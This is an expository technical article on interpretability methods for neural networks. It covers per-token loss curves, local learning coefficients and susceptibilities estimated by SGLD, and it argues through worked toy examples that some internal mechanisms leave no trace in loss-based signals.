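# Mechanisms invisible to loss-based developmental signals in neural network training

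## What per-token loss curves and susceptibilities measure

Interpretability research tries to identify the computations a trained neural network has learned and the parts of the network that carry them out. Most of this work starts from a behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which researchers define a task, build a dataset for it, find one set of parts that accounts for the network's performance, and take that set to be the mechanism. This works for behaviours that researchers have thought of, but a network may have learned many others, so a second family of methods starts without a task. These methods use ordinary text and the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to look for groups of predictions that the network learned at the same time or that depend on its parts in the same way. Many of them follow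 a network through its training, hence the name "developmental interpretability".

Loss-based methods rely on two main signals, which determine what the methods can find and what they are bound to miss. The first is the curve of the loss on a single token over training. The second is the susceptibility, a number that relates the loss on a token to the loss attributable to one part of the network when the weights move slightly.

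### Loss, checkpoints and components

Developers train a language model to predict text one piece at a time. The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, spaces. Given a context x, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that define it, so that the token y that really came next receives more probability. The per-token loss is the negative logarithm of that probability,

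ℓ_xy(w) = −log p(y | x, w),

where w stands for all the weights together. A token with probability one half has a loss of about 0.69, a token with probability one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6, and a token predicted with certainty has a loss of zero. The average of this quantity over the training text is the average loss L(w). Training moves the weights downhill on it in small steps, and developers save copies of the weights along the way. Each copy is a checkpoint.

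Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. Components are named parts with their own weights, such as attention heads and MLP blocks. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. "Mechanism" is a broader term for any internal structure that computes something, whether or not it currently affects the output.

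The standard example of a circuit is the induction circuit, which predicts "B" after "A" when "A B" appeared earlier in the text. A previous-token head in an early layer marks each position with the token before it, and an induction head in a later layer attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the token there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that in the models first studied, this ability emerged within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and that the average loss showed only a small bump at the time.

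Researchers usually test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing or replacing its output and seeing how the predictions change. An ablation tests only one checkpoint. As Barez and colleagues point out, ablating an induction head in the finished model can show that the model's ability now depends on the head, but not that the ability arose because the circuit formed.

### From loss curves to shared mechanisms

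A per-token loss curve shows the loss on one token in one fixed context at every checkpoint. Ideally, the token comes from text that the model did not train on. The average loss is the mean of all such curves, so it can be smooth even when none of them is.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, examined this in more than a hundred training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters (weights). A typical token's loss stays on a plateau, falls within a short interval, and then settles on a lower plateau. They fitted each curve with an S-shaped function,

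ℓ_i(t) ≈ b_i + Δ_i · (1 − σ(s_i · (t − τ_i))),

where σ is the logistic function, b_i the final level of the loss, Δ_i the size of the drop and s_i its steepness. The remaining parameter, τ_i, is the learning time of the token, the middle of its main descent. When they trained again from different random seeds, the same token tended to drop at about the same point. The distribution of learning times, combined with one shared shape for the drop, was enough to reproduce the slope of the average loss. The team presents the S-curve as a convenient way of extracting the main event from noisy data and makes no claim that learning follows it exactly. A token that improves twice, for two reasons, still gets a single τ.

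An earlier study, described by Barez and colleagues, is consistent with this. It followed one million held-out tokens through five training runs and found that models first learn frequent tokens and tokens in short, frequent contexts, and reach lower final loss on them. The loss on individual tokens also rose and fell suddenly, at consistent points across runs.

Mechanisms have to be inferred from loss curves. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) make this inference explicitly in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They cluster the loss curves of individual examples, and when examples in a group change together, they take this as "implying that they rely on the same conceptual breakthrough". They also name two ways this inference can fail. One example may depend on several breakthroughs, so its curve matches different groups at different times. Two unrelated concepts may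 also be learned at the same time, in which case the clustering merges them.

Their own test case contains a failure of this sort. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, and recorded the loss on 5,000 output tokens every 20 steps. Clustering the raw curves substantially recovered each digit's position in the answer, since the positions have clearly different curves, but it did not recover carrying. In the purest cluster they found, only 51 per cent of the tokens involved a carry. When they instead split each change in loss into contributions from different directions of movement in weight space, the purest cluster reached 97 per cent. The training run therefore contained a trace of carrying that the shape of the raw loss curves did not separate out. Similar curves are decent evidence of a shared mechanism when mechanisms form at different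 times and each token depends mostly on one of them, but weak evidence otherwise.

### Shaking the weights: the localized posterior and the LLC

A loss curve compares a model across checkpoints, while a susceptibility is measured at a single checkpoint by perturbing the weights. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Timaeus, introduced susceptibilities to interpretability by analogy with physics. The magnetic susceptibility of a material is the change in its magnetisation per unit of applied magnetic field. In the neural version, a small change in the training data replaces the field, and a number associated with one component of the model replaces the magnetisation.

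The construction needs a precise notion of "disturbing the weights". Write w₀ for the weights at the checkpoint. The localized posterior assigns every other weight setting w a probability

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w₀‖² ).

Here L_n is the average loss on a sample of n sequences. The first term favours weights with low loss, and the number nβ sets how strongly. The second term acts like a spring that pulls w back towards w₀, with stiffness γ. Together they pick out weight settings that lie near the trained ones and perform about as well. ("Posterior" is the Bayesian word for a distribution over hypotheses after seeing data. Here the hypotheses are weight settings.)

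No one can average over such a distribution exactly when it has millions of dimensions, so researchers draw samples from it. The tool is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which amounts to gradient descent with deliberate noise:

w ← w − (ε/2) · ( nβ · ∇L_batch(w) + γ · (w − w₀) ) + Gaussian noise of variance ε.

Each step moves the weights down the loss gradient on a small batch of text, pulls them back towards w₀, and adds random noise. For their main model, Baker and colleagues set γ = 300, nβ = 30 and ε = 0.001, and they ran four chains of 100 draws for per-token susceptibilities. With these settings, in a direction that does not affect the loss, only the pull towards w₀ limits the noise, and each weight varies with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

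The same samples yield an older quantity that the susceptibility builds on, the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Consider all the weight settings near w₀ whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than some small amount e. As e shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks too, roughly in proportion to e^λ (up to logarithmic factors), and the exponent λ is the LLC. A direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes 1/2 to λ. A direction in which it rises only as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and a direction in which it does not change at all contributes nothing. A low LLC therefore means that the loss pins the weights down loosely, and that the solution is simple in the sense of needing few precisely set numbers. The estimator is short:

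λ̂ = nβ · ( ⟨L_n(w)⟩ − L_n(w₀) ),

with ⟨·⟩ for the average over the localized posterior. Shake the weights, see how much the loss goes up on average, and scale.

Barez and colleagues report that the estimated LLCs of small transformers change during training at the same time as known developmental events, such as the formation of induction heads. They add that this evidence is largely retrospective, because researchers matched the changes to events afterwards and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition. Their survey also covers refined LLCs, which vary only one head's weights. In a two-layer model, heads of the same type ended up with similar refined LLCs and similar curves over training, although the measure does not need the types to be specified in advance. The same work found a previously undocumented circuit of "multigram" heads, which handle common token sequences whose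 tokens need not be adjacent.

### The susceptibility of a component to a token

Take a component C, say one attention head, and split the weights into those of C, written v, and all the others, written u. An observable is any function of the weights whose average over the localized posterior one wants to track. The observable for C is

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u₀) · ( L(w) − L(w₀) ).

The delta function δ holds every weight outside C at its trained value, so only the extra loss from perturbing C remains. The average of this extra loss is, up to a constant factor, the refined LLC of C.

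Now change the data a little. Replace the training distribution q by a mixture (1 − h) · q + h · q′, where q′ might be computer code or legal text, or a single token in a single context. The new distribution changes the average loss, which changes the localized posterior, which changes the average of φ_C. The susceptibility is the rate of that last change at h = 0, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ_C⟩/dh.

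Calculating this looks as though it would require a new posterior for every change of data. It does not, because the derivative can be taken by hand. The posterior weights each w by exp(−nβ · L(w)), so differentiating with respect to h brings down a factor −nβ · ΔL, where ΔL is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. Differentiating the normalising constant produces the product of the two separate averages with the opposite sign, and the 1/nβ in front cancels. A mean of a product minus a product of means is a covariance, so χ = −Cov[φ_C, ΔL]. For one token y in one context x this becomes

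χ_xy = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L].

We can thus compute the response to a change in the data from fluctuations that occur with the data unchanged. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which applies susceptibilities to the preference data behind reward models, connects this method to linear response theory, the branch of physics where this identity is standard. Because the theory is linear, the formula gives the response to an infinitesimal change and is not guaranteed to be accurate for large ones.

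The susceptibility to a whole dataset is the average of the per-token susceptibilities over that dataset. Baker and colleagues checked this relation in their estimates. Across heads and datasets, the two quantities correlated at 0.958, with a slope of 9.79, compared with the slope of 10 implied by their mixing proportion of one tenth.

The delta function in φ_C takes some care in practice. No sampler can hit an exact delta by chance, so the estimator runs two kinds of SGLD chain. In every term that contains φ_C, only the weights of C move. In the remaining term, the plain average of ℓ_xy − L, all the weights move. Write g for ℓ_xy − L, the token's loss relative to the average, and use the subscripts C and "all" for the two kinds of chain. Then the estimate is

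χ̂ = −⟨φ_C · g⟩_C + ⟨φ_C⟩_C · ⟨g⟩_all,

and a line of algebra turns it into

χ̂ = −Cov_C[φ_C, g] − ⟨φ_C⟩_C · ( ⟨g⟩_C − ⟨g⟩_all ).

The first term is the expected covariance when only C varies. The second corrects for the fact that the two averages of g come from different distributions. Its last part, ⟨g⟩_all, does not depend on C. It measures how poorly the network predicts the token, relative to other tokens, when the entire network is perturbed, and it appears in every component's susceptibility, differing only in scale. This is one plausible reason that, in all the experiments, every head responds to a given token in much the same way.

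The sign of a susceptibility has an interpretation once one subtracts each component's average over tokens. If the value for a head and token is negative, the covariance is positive, so changes to the head's weights that hurt the model overall also tend to raise the loss on that token. This is expected if the head helps to predict the token, and Baker and colleagues say that the head *expresses* the continuation. If the value is positive, changes that damage the head tend to make the token more probable, so the head was lowering its probability, perhaps by raising that of another continuation. They say that this head *suppresses* the token. This interpretation is somewhat inexact because it treats the susceptibility as an ordinary covariance, ignoring the correction term above. The team also looked for a simple relation between these labels and the older practice of labelling neurons as promoting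 or suppressing tokens according to their direct effect on the output, but did not find one.

Each token in context thus receives one number per component, and these numbers form its susceptibility vector. If the components are a model's 16 attention heads, each token is a point in a 16-dimensional space, and a sample of text is a cloud of points. Two tokens lie close together when the components respond to them similarly. The group at Timaeus calls the analysis of this cloud structural inference.

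### What the methods have found

Baker and colleagues studied a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads each and no MLP blocks, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the matrix of susceptibilities. One direction accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. All heads vary together along this direction, which mostly separates the starts of words from their ends.

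The second direction has positive loadings for every head that earlier work had assigned to this model's induction circuit (two induction heads, two previous-token heads and a current-token head) and negative loadings for every other head. In the data, it contrasts word endings with repeated sequences of the induction type. The split between circuit and non-circuit heads recurred in all four models trained from different seeds. A third direction corresponds only loosely to heads that match closing brackets.

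This is a success because the decomposition makes no reference to induction. However, the circuit was already known, and the direction that reveals it carries under 2 per cent of the variance in one layer and about 0.4 per cent in the other. The dominant pattern reflects word boundaries, and an analysis that stopped there would have missed the circuit.

The team also compared susceptibilities with per-token loss and with the change in loss after ablation. In the heads and datasets they show, the correlations are close to zero, probably because susceptibilities carry information that the other two measures lack. The correlations could also be low if susceptibilities were mostly noise, but this is unlikely because the induction pattern recurs across four seeds.

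In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training by plotting its susceptibility vectors at successive checkpoints with UMAP, which reduces high-dimensional points to two or three dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. At step 900, the cloud of points is thin and shows little separation by token type. By the end of training, at step 49,900, the cloud has separated into bands, and the induction tokens have moved apart from the rest as the induction circuit formed.

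The cloud also grew a protrusion of spaces, newlines and similar tokens that nobody had been looking for. In their embryology study, Wang and colleagues call it the "spacing fin" and describe it as dedicated to counting space tokens. They acknowledge that UMAP can mislead, because it distorts global arrangement and tends to show data as evenly dense when they are not, so they restrict their claims to large-scale features that depend on which points are neighbours in the original space. A follow-up, *Patterning* (2026), reports stunting the fin by altering the training data, and growing a similar fin for delimiters. The fin is the best example so far of a discovery rather than a rediscovery, but it is a shape in the space of responses. The interventions show that the training data control that shape, and identifying the heads and the algorithm that do the counting will take further work.

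The largest catalogue comes from *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026). They computed susceptibility vectors for Pythia-14M, a public model with 14 million parameters, using 60,000 token sequences from each of 13 parts of the Pile, or 780,000 in all. They subtracted each token's mean over the heads to remove the shared response, then linked every vector to its 45 nearest neighbours. They searched this graph for groups with low conductance, meaning that only a small share of a group's links lead outside it.

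The search starts from a random point and ranks the points around it by how often a random walk visits them when the walk keeps jumping back to the start. It then cuts the ranking where the conductance is lowest and takes the points above the cut as a group. If the group contains nearly every point the walk reached, the algorithm treats those points as part of the dense main body of the cloud and discards them all. If the group has fewer than 20 members, it discards the starting point as isolated. Otherwise it records the group as a cluster. The search repeats until less than 0.1 per cent of the points remain unvisited.

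The analysis produced 510 clusters, many of which group tokens by how they are used rather than by which token they are. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics fall in different clusters, as do the opening parentheses in f(x) and in lists such as (a), (b), (c). Different tokens can also share a cluster, as the letters h, u, y, o and w do when they are variable names after a multiplication sign. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the team reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90 per cent of their members. About half of the 510 also match features from sparse autoencoders, a separate interpretability method. When the team recomputed susceptibilities with larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, the original clusters were still more cohesive than random groups, but fresh clustering on those models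 gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358.

The 510 groups are only those that stood apart from the main body of tokens. The procedure discards the dense middle by design, so the count leaves out whatever the model does with the tokens there.

### What the authors claim for coverage

These papers describe the breadth of their methods in different words. Baker and colleagues offer a method for discovering internal structure and attributing it to patterns in data. The embryology study describes "a powerful, holistic lens" on how networks develop that can go beyond validation and uncover new mechanisms. Gordon and colleagues write that their clusters reflect both patterns in the data and "internal structure that has formed in response" to them. Formally, a pattern here is a mode, a link between a group of contexts and a group of continuations.

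None of these papers claims that its methods find everything. *Towards Spectroscopy* ends by suggesting that its method could usefully complement existing tools. But because the method starts from no task and returns hundreds of interpretable groups, readers may take those groups as more or less a list of what the model has learned. That reading assumes high task-agnostic coverage, which is the share of a model's mechanisms that a method finds without being told which behaviours to look for. The papers provide evidence of mechanisms the methods find, but calculating the share would also require a full list of the mechanisms in a model, and none of the papers has such a list for a language model.

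*Structural Inference* names sampling quality as its main weakness, because the effect of the SGLD settings is poorly understood and successive draws are correlated. The method is also expensive, since each component needs its own chains. One checkpoint cost around $2,000 for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion. The paper calls it an open question whether "more complex data analysis reveals complex structures in larger models". Gordon and colleagues add that their results come from a single family of models, that the cluster boundaries depend on the algorithm's settings, and that no one had yet demonstrated the approach at frontier scale.

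*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) argues that the susceptibility framework also leaves untested whether a response is reproducible. The framework estimates averages under a posterior around one checkpoint, so it provides no independent continuations of training whose variability could be compared with the differences between checkpoints.

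Much of the disagreement over coverage is about definitions. *Structural Inference* takes its definition of internal structure from condensed matter physics, where structure is whatever causes the patterns in a system's responses to outside disturbance. In practice, it equates structure, to first order, with the patterns in the matrix of susceptibilities. By this definition, a mechanism that does not affect the responses is not structure, so the method cannot be said to miss it, but the method can miss mechanisms in the wider sense of anything inside the network that computes something.

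### One point in weight space, or a neighbourhood

The loss on a token at a checkpoint depends only on the weights at that checkpoint, and a per-token loss curve records one such value for each checkpoint. A susceptibility instead depends on how losses vary over a region around the checkpoint in weight space, and nβ and γ determine the size of that region.

A toy network with two weights shows the difference. Its output is ab, its target is 1, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, b = ½ give the same output and exactly zero loss, so no measurement of loss at those points can distinguish them. But if we treat a as a component and perturb it by d, the loss rises by d²/2 in the first network and only d²/8 in the second, where b = ½ halves the change in output. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300 as above, the average increase in loss from perturbing a is about 0.0015 in the first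 network and 0.0004 in the second.

A susceptibility can therefore differ between two networks that arrive at the same predictions in different ways, while per-token loss cannot. It is still a loss-based signal, because the covariance is between the average loss as one component varies and the loss on one token. The formula contains no activations and no direct description of what a component computes, so internal structure can affect a susceptibility only by changing a prediction somewhere in the region the sampler explores.

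## When internal structure leaves no trace in the loss

Per-token loss depends on the weights only through the model's output probabilities. Suppose two weight settings w and w′ satisfy p(y | x, w) = p(y | x, w′) for every context x and next token y in the evaluation text. Then ℓ_xy(w) = ℓ_xy(w′) for each of those tokens, so loss measurements on that text cannot distinguish the two settings. If training moves from w to w′ through settings that all give these same probabilities, every loss curve on that text stays flat.

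Two models can compute different functions and still have equal losses. The loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the token that came next, so two models that both give that token probability 0.6 have the same loss on it, even if they divide the remaining 0.4 differently. The difference would show up in the loss if the same context appeared again with a different next token, but long contexts rarely repeat.

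The condition also covers only the evaluation text. In *Patterning*, small transformers learn to classify strings of brackets, and two algorithms solve the training set perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The two algorithms classify the string ")(" differently, but the training data contain nothing like it. A researcher who already suspects the difference can write such a string and measure the loss on it. A method that starts from ordinary text would include one only by chance.

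He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, turn this limit into a general theorem about evidence. For a claim about a network's mechanism θ, they define

D* = max_r min_θ′ Σ_a r_a · KL(P_a ‖ P′_a),

where a runs over the experiments on offer, r_a is the share of trials spent on each, and θ′ runs over the mechanisms that would make the claim false. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the average evidence that one trial yields against θ′. If D* is zero, a procedure that wrongly asserts the claim at most a fraction α of the time will also assert it at most a fraction α of the time when it is true, whatever the sample size. If D* is positive, certifying the claim takes at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

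Their example is a pair of small systems with the same output probabilities two steps after every input. In one, a recurrent network, the input reaches the output through all the other units, and in the other it travels down a single chain. D* is zero for experiments that set the input and read the output at that delay. Recording one interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. Loss is a function of the output, so the same theorem applies to it.

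### Two weights and one function

The toy network in the previous section had two weights and no input. If it instead computes f(x) = a·b·x, with target x and E[x²] = 1, the average loss is still ½(ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (4, ¼) both give zero loss on every input. They also have the same LLC, ½, because near either point the loss rises quadratically away from the curve ab = 1 and stays constant along it.

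The curvature in each weight differs between the two settings. The second derivative of the loss is b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b, so from the first setting to the second, the curvature in a falls from 1 to 1/16 and the curvature in b rises from 1 to 16.

This matters because SGLD samples at a finite temperature, with a spring pulling the weights back. Treat one weight as the component, hold the other fixed, and write μ for the curvature. Under the localized posterior, the displacement of the weight has variance 1/(nβμ + γ), so the average excess loss is ½μ/(nβμ + γ). Multiplying by nβ gives the estimated refined LLC of the component,

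λ̂ = ½ · cμ/(1 + cμ), with c = nβ/γ.

For c = 10 the two settings compare as follows.

| Quantity | (a, b) = (1, 1) | (a, b) = (4, ¼) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on every input | 0 | 0 |
| LLC | ½ | ½ |
| Curvature in a | 1 | 1/16 |
| Curvature in b | 1 | 16 |
| Estimated refined LLC of a | 0.455 | 0.192 |
| Estimated refined LLC of b | 0.455 | 0.497 |

As c grows, all four estimates approach ½, the correct value, so the differences come from the spring. With the settings that Baker and colleagues used for their main model, c is only 0.1 and the gap is much wider. The estimate for a falls from 0.045 to 0.003, and the estimate for b rises from 0.045 to 0.308. Susceptibilities have the same dependence because they use the same observable and sampler. The sensitivity that lets them separate networks with identical losses also lets them change when the weights have changed but the computation has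 not. Someone comparing the two columns as successive checkpoints might wrongly conclude that the computation had moved from a to b.

Real networks have many such directions. A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number k and dividing its outgoing weights by k does not change the function. An attention head's value matrix V and output matrix O affect the predictions only through the product OV, so replacing them with MV and OM⁻¹ changes nothing for any invertible matrix M. Permutations are also symmetries, since exchanging two units in a layer, along with all their weights, gives the same function at a distant point in weight space. A layer of 100 units has 100! such arrangements. Unlike rescaling, a permutation does not give the weights a continuous path along which the function stays the same.

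Whether one of these changes affects a susceptibility depends on whether it preserves distances. The spring and the noise in SGLD are the same in every direction in weight space, so the sampler's behavior around w₀ depends only on the loss and on Euclidean distance. Permuting two heads preserves distances, and their susceptibilities swap places. Rotating the space between a head's value and output matrices also preserves distances. Rescaling does not, so one control is to multiply a head's value matrix by 2, halve its output matrix, and recompute the susceptibilities. Any clusters that move reflect how the weights happen to express the function.

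### When a susceptibility is zero

Susceptibilities also miss some structure, because χ_xy = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L] is zero whenever the component's observable does not covary with the token's loss relative to the average. *Patterning in Practice* explains this using weight settings sampled from the posterior. Increasing a token's share of the data makes the settings that predict it relatively badly less probable and the others more probable. If the observable has no linear relation to the token's relative loss across the sampled settings, these shifts in probability leave the observable's mean unchanged.

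This can happen to a component that is plainly at work. In the toy network, the loss on a single input x is ½x²(ab − 1)², which is x² times the average loss. If only a moves, the main term of its susceptibility works out as

(nβ)² · χ_x = −½ · (x² − 1) · (cμ/(1 + cμ))².

(The correction term in the practical estimator is also proportional to x² − 1.) At (1, 1) with c = 10, this is −1.24 for x = 2, zero for x = 1, and +0.41 for x = 0. Yet setting a to zero would destroy the prediction at x = 1. At x = 0 the output is zero whatever a is, but by Baker and colleagues' reading of the signs, a "suppresses" the answer there.

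Because L is subtracted, a susceptibility measures whether a component matters more to a given token than to the average token. If every prediction depended on a component to exactly the same degree, that component's susceptibility would be zero for every token.

*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026), an introduction to the theory, gives an example that leads to another kind of zero. A single weight is displaced by d, and the average loss is (κ/2)d² + (α/6)d³ plus a fourth-order term. To leading order, the covariance of d² with d is −2α/(κ³(nβ)²), which vanishes if the loss has no cubic term. This matters for susceptibilities because, near a minimum of the average loss, the observable φ_C behaves like d², while the loss on one token usually has a nonzero slope and so varies roughly linearly with d.

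For example, two equally common tokens might have losses 1 + d + ½d² and 1 − d + ½d², where d is a weight's displacement. Their average loss is 1 + ½d², which is lowest at d = 0. Moving the weight by 0.1 from there raises the first token's loss by 0.105 and lowers the second's by 0.095, while the average rises by only 0.005. The weight trades off the two predictions, and both are far more sensitive to it than the average is. But the sampler visits positive and negative displacements equally often, so both tokens' susceptibilities are zero.

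Elliott and Murfet's general formula for the response of the whole model's loss has two parts. One compares the curvature of the token's loss with the average curvature, and the other combines the token's slope with the cubic terms. They set the curvature part aside because it averages to zero over the data, and they take the structured susceptibilities found in language models as direct evidence of cubic terms. This inference seems a little hasty, because the toy network's loss is exactly quadratic in a, yet its susceptibilities still differ between x = 0, x = 1 and x = 2.

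A different observable can recover what φ_C misses. If the observable is the displacement d, its covariance with either token's relative loss is plus or minus the variance of d, which is not zero. The observable can also be the loss on one token, measured as the other token is given more weight. Elliott and Murfet call the table of such responses the influence matrix. In this example the entry is positive, because more weight on one token raises the expected loss on the other. This reveals the conflict but does not show which component it is in. *Patterning in Practice* cites Elliott and Murfet on this dependence on the choice of observable. Its success in correcting biased reward models is good evidence for linear response as a tool, but because its own observables are losses on parts of a benchmark, it does not test whether component susceptibilities find components.

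Temperature matters as well, as Elliott and Murfet illustrate with a simulated magnet. They arrange spins on a 20 × 20 grid, each pointing up or down and tending to align with its neighbours, and build a wall down the middle with a gap one site wide. They then measure how a single spin in the left half covaries with the total spin of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance with the left half can be 25 or more times the covariance with the right half, so the wall is easy to detect. Near the critical temperature, where order spreads across the whole grid, correlations pass through the gap and the ratio falls towards 1, although the wall has not changed. For a neural network, the settings nβ and γ take the place of temperature, so whether an internal division is detectable may depend on their values.

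More data will not fill these gaps. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, prove that the estimators of susceptibilities are consistent and, for large n, unbiased, so if the true covariance is zero, a larger sample brings the estimate closer to zero. *Patterning in Practice* adds that theory does not yet describe the bias at finite n well, so a small non-zero value is not reliable evidence of a connection.

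Susceptibilities can still be informative in other cases. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) constructs a minimal case in which they detect a direction of error that does not appear in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Elliott and Murfet also describe results for noisy Turing machines made of a controller and two subroutines, each handling its own class of symbols. In these machines, the blocks of the susceptibility matrix that pair one subroutine with the other's symbols have rank at most two, so the matrix reflects the program's division into subroutines.

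### Same outputs, different internals

Rescaling a and b leaves the computation the same in any ordinary sense, but that is much harder to claim for some other pairs of networks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Each image is produced by a small network that receives the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the image shows the network's output for every possible input. The researchers rewrote an evolved network that draws a skull as a standard layered network, without altering its computation, and trained another network by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull.

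The evolved and trained networks produce matching outputs, but their internal structure looks very different. Each hidden unit's activity can also be displayed as an image. In the evolved networks, many of these images show coherent features, such as parts of a face, while in the trained networks they tend to be disorderly patchworks. Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly structure a fractured entangled representation, in which the network handles one regularity in several disconnected places and mixes it with others that should be independent. In a unified factored representation, each regularity has its own single mechanism. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations, including in large models. Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture, which they offer as an analogy for language models.

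At the end of training, the loss on each pixel doesn't distinguish the evolved network's skull from the trained network's, but susceptibilities probably would. Changing one particular weight in the evolved network opens the skull's mouth smoothly, while changing a weight in the trained network tends to distort the picture incoherently. The losses on different pixels should therefore covary differently in the two networks as the weights vary.

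In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analyze the problem mathematically in two-layer linear networks. These networks compute W₂W₁x, with matrices in place of a and b, and their hidden representation is W₁x. They find that two networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations, and that networks with similar representations can compute different functions. Their simulations extend the analysis to nonlinear networks.

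They also find that this freedom shrinks when a network must withstand noise in its weights, which requires task-specific representations. The toy network helps explain why. If we add independent noise of variance σ² to both weights, the expected loss becomes ½σ²(a² + b²) + ½σ⁴. For small σ, that is about σ² at (1, 1) and 8σ² at (4, ¼), so robustness to noise favours the balanced setting. If the noise in ordinary training has a similar effect, trained networks may differ less in hidden ways than the symmetries allow. This would help susceptibilities in particular, because they would depend less on arbitrary scales.

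### Is it a mechanism if it changes no output?

One could reply to all of these cases that structure with no effect on the outputs is not a mechanism, so a method loses nothing by missing it. *Observable Geometry of Singular Statistical Models* (Plummer, 2026) develops a version of this view, in which the real object of study is the set of probability distributions a model can produce, and the weights are only coordinates on it. If moving the weights in some direction leaves the output distribution unchanged to first order, then quantities computed from that distribution alone are also unchanged to first order. Plummer regards this as a merit because it removes artefacts of parameterization. Susceptibilities lack this merit, because which weight settings count as neighbours of the trained ones depends on the parameterization.

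Some interpretability research already applies this view. *Dead Directions* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Bushnaq and colleagues that looks for features after removing linear dependences among a layer's activations and among the gradients passed back through it.

The reply seems right for rescaling, but for the skulls it becomes hard to defend as soon as training resumes. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with pairs of networks that fit the same target equally well, one unified and one fractured. They fine-tuned each network on part of its inputs, first towards a variation of the target and then back to the original. After repeating this cycle many times, they measured the loss on the inputs left out of fine-tuning. One experiment used the function |x|, fine-tuning only on x ≥ 0 and testing on x < 0, and another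 used images.

The unified networks forgot substantially less when the variation suited their internal organisation, as with a slightly different slope for |x|. An asymmetric target or too large a change in slope could break that organisation and bring the forgetting back. The unified networks were designed by hand or came from Picbreeder, so something else about them might have explained the advantage. To test this, Lehman and Stanley trained fresh networks to copy the unified representations, and these also forgot less. So two networks with equal losses can make different predictions after further training on identical data because their internal organisation differs.

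Sensitivity to further training is too generous a test by itself, however. Fine-tune the toy network towards f(x) = 1.1x. To first order, its slope changes at a rate proportional to a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, ¼), so mere rescaling makes it learn eight times as fast. What rescaling does not affect here is the behaviour on inputs left out of the fine-tuning, because negative inputs follow the same slope as positive ones in both cases. The fractured and unified networks differ precisely in their behaviour on such inputs. (The line is less clean in a larger network, where rescaling some units and not others changes which of them learn fastest.)

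Experiments on the activations offer a sharper test. He and colleagues use interchange interventions, in which they run a network on one input, replace the activations of selected components with those from a second input, and check whether the output now follows the second input. In the toy network, replacing the hidden value ax with ax′ gives the output x′ at both weight settings, so the test does not detect rescaling, but it can detect other internal differences. In two training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task in one run, while the other run needed five. The accuracies were 99 and 97 per cent. Loss curves might still distinguish these runs, because similar accuracy does not imply identical loss on every token. But the result makes it hard to argue that only the outputs deserve the word "mechanism",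 as do backup components, which change no output until another component fails.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, checked susceptibilities against an experiment on activations. They trained a simulated mouse to reach a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid, using regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, in place of the loss. Mouse and cheese were placed at random, so no direction had an advantage, and the trained agents took a shortest path from every starting position. Yet in 79 per cent of 101 training runs, the susceptibilities for starting positions in one or two of the four directions from the cheese differed clearly from the rest. These directions varied between runs and depended mostly on the initial weights.

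An asymmetry like that could be an accident of scale, as in the toy network, but the steering test that followed helps to rule that out. The team recorded a layer's activations, recorded them again with the cheese mirrored to the other side of the mouse, and found the smallest multiple of the difference that made the agent stop heading for the cheese. Rescaling a layer would rescale the difference along with the activations, so the multiple would stay the same. In the last hidden layer, the directions identified from the susceptibilities were harder to steer away from in 76 per cent of the runs tested. The third convolutional block and the other fully connected layer gave similar results, while the second block showed no clear difference and the first showed a slight one in the opposite direction. In the later layers, at least, the susceptibilities reflected a difference in how the agents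 compute that was not visible in their near-optimal behaviour.

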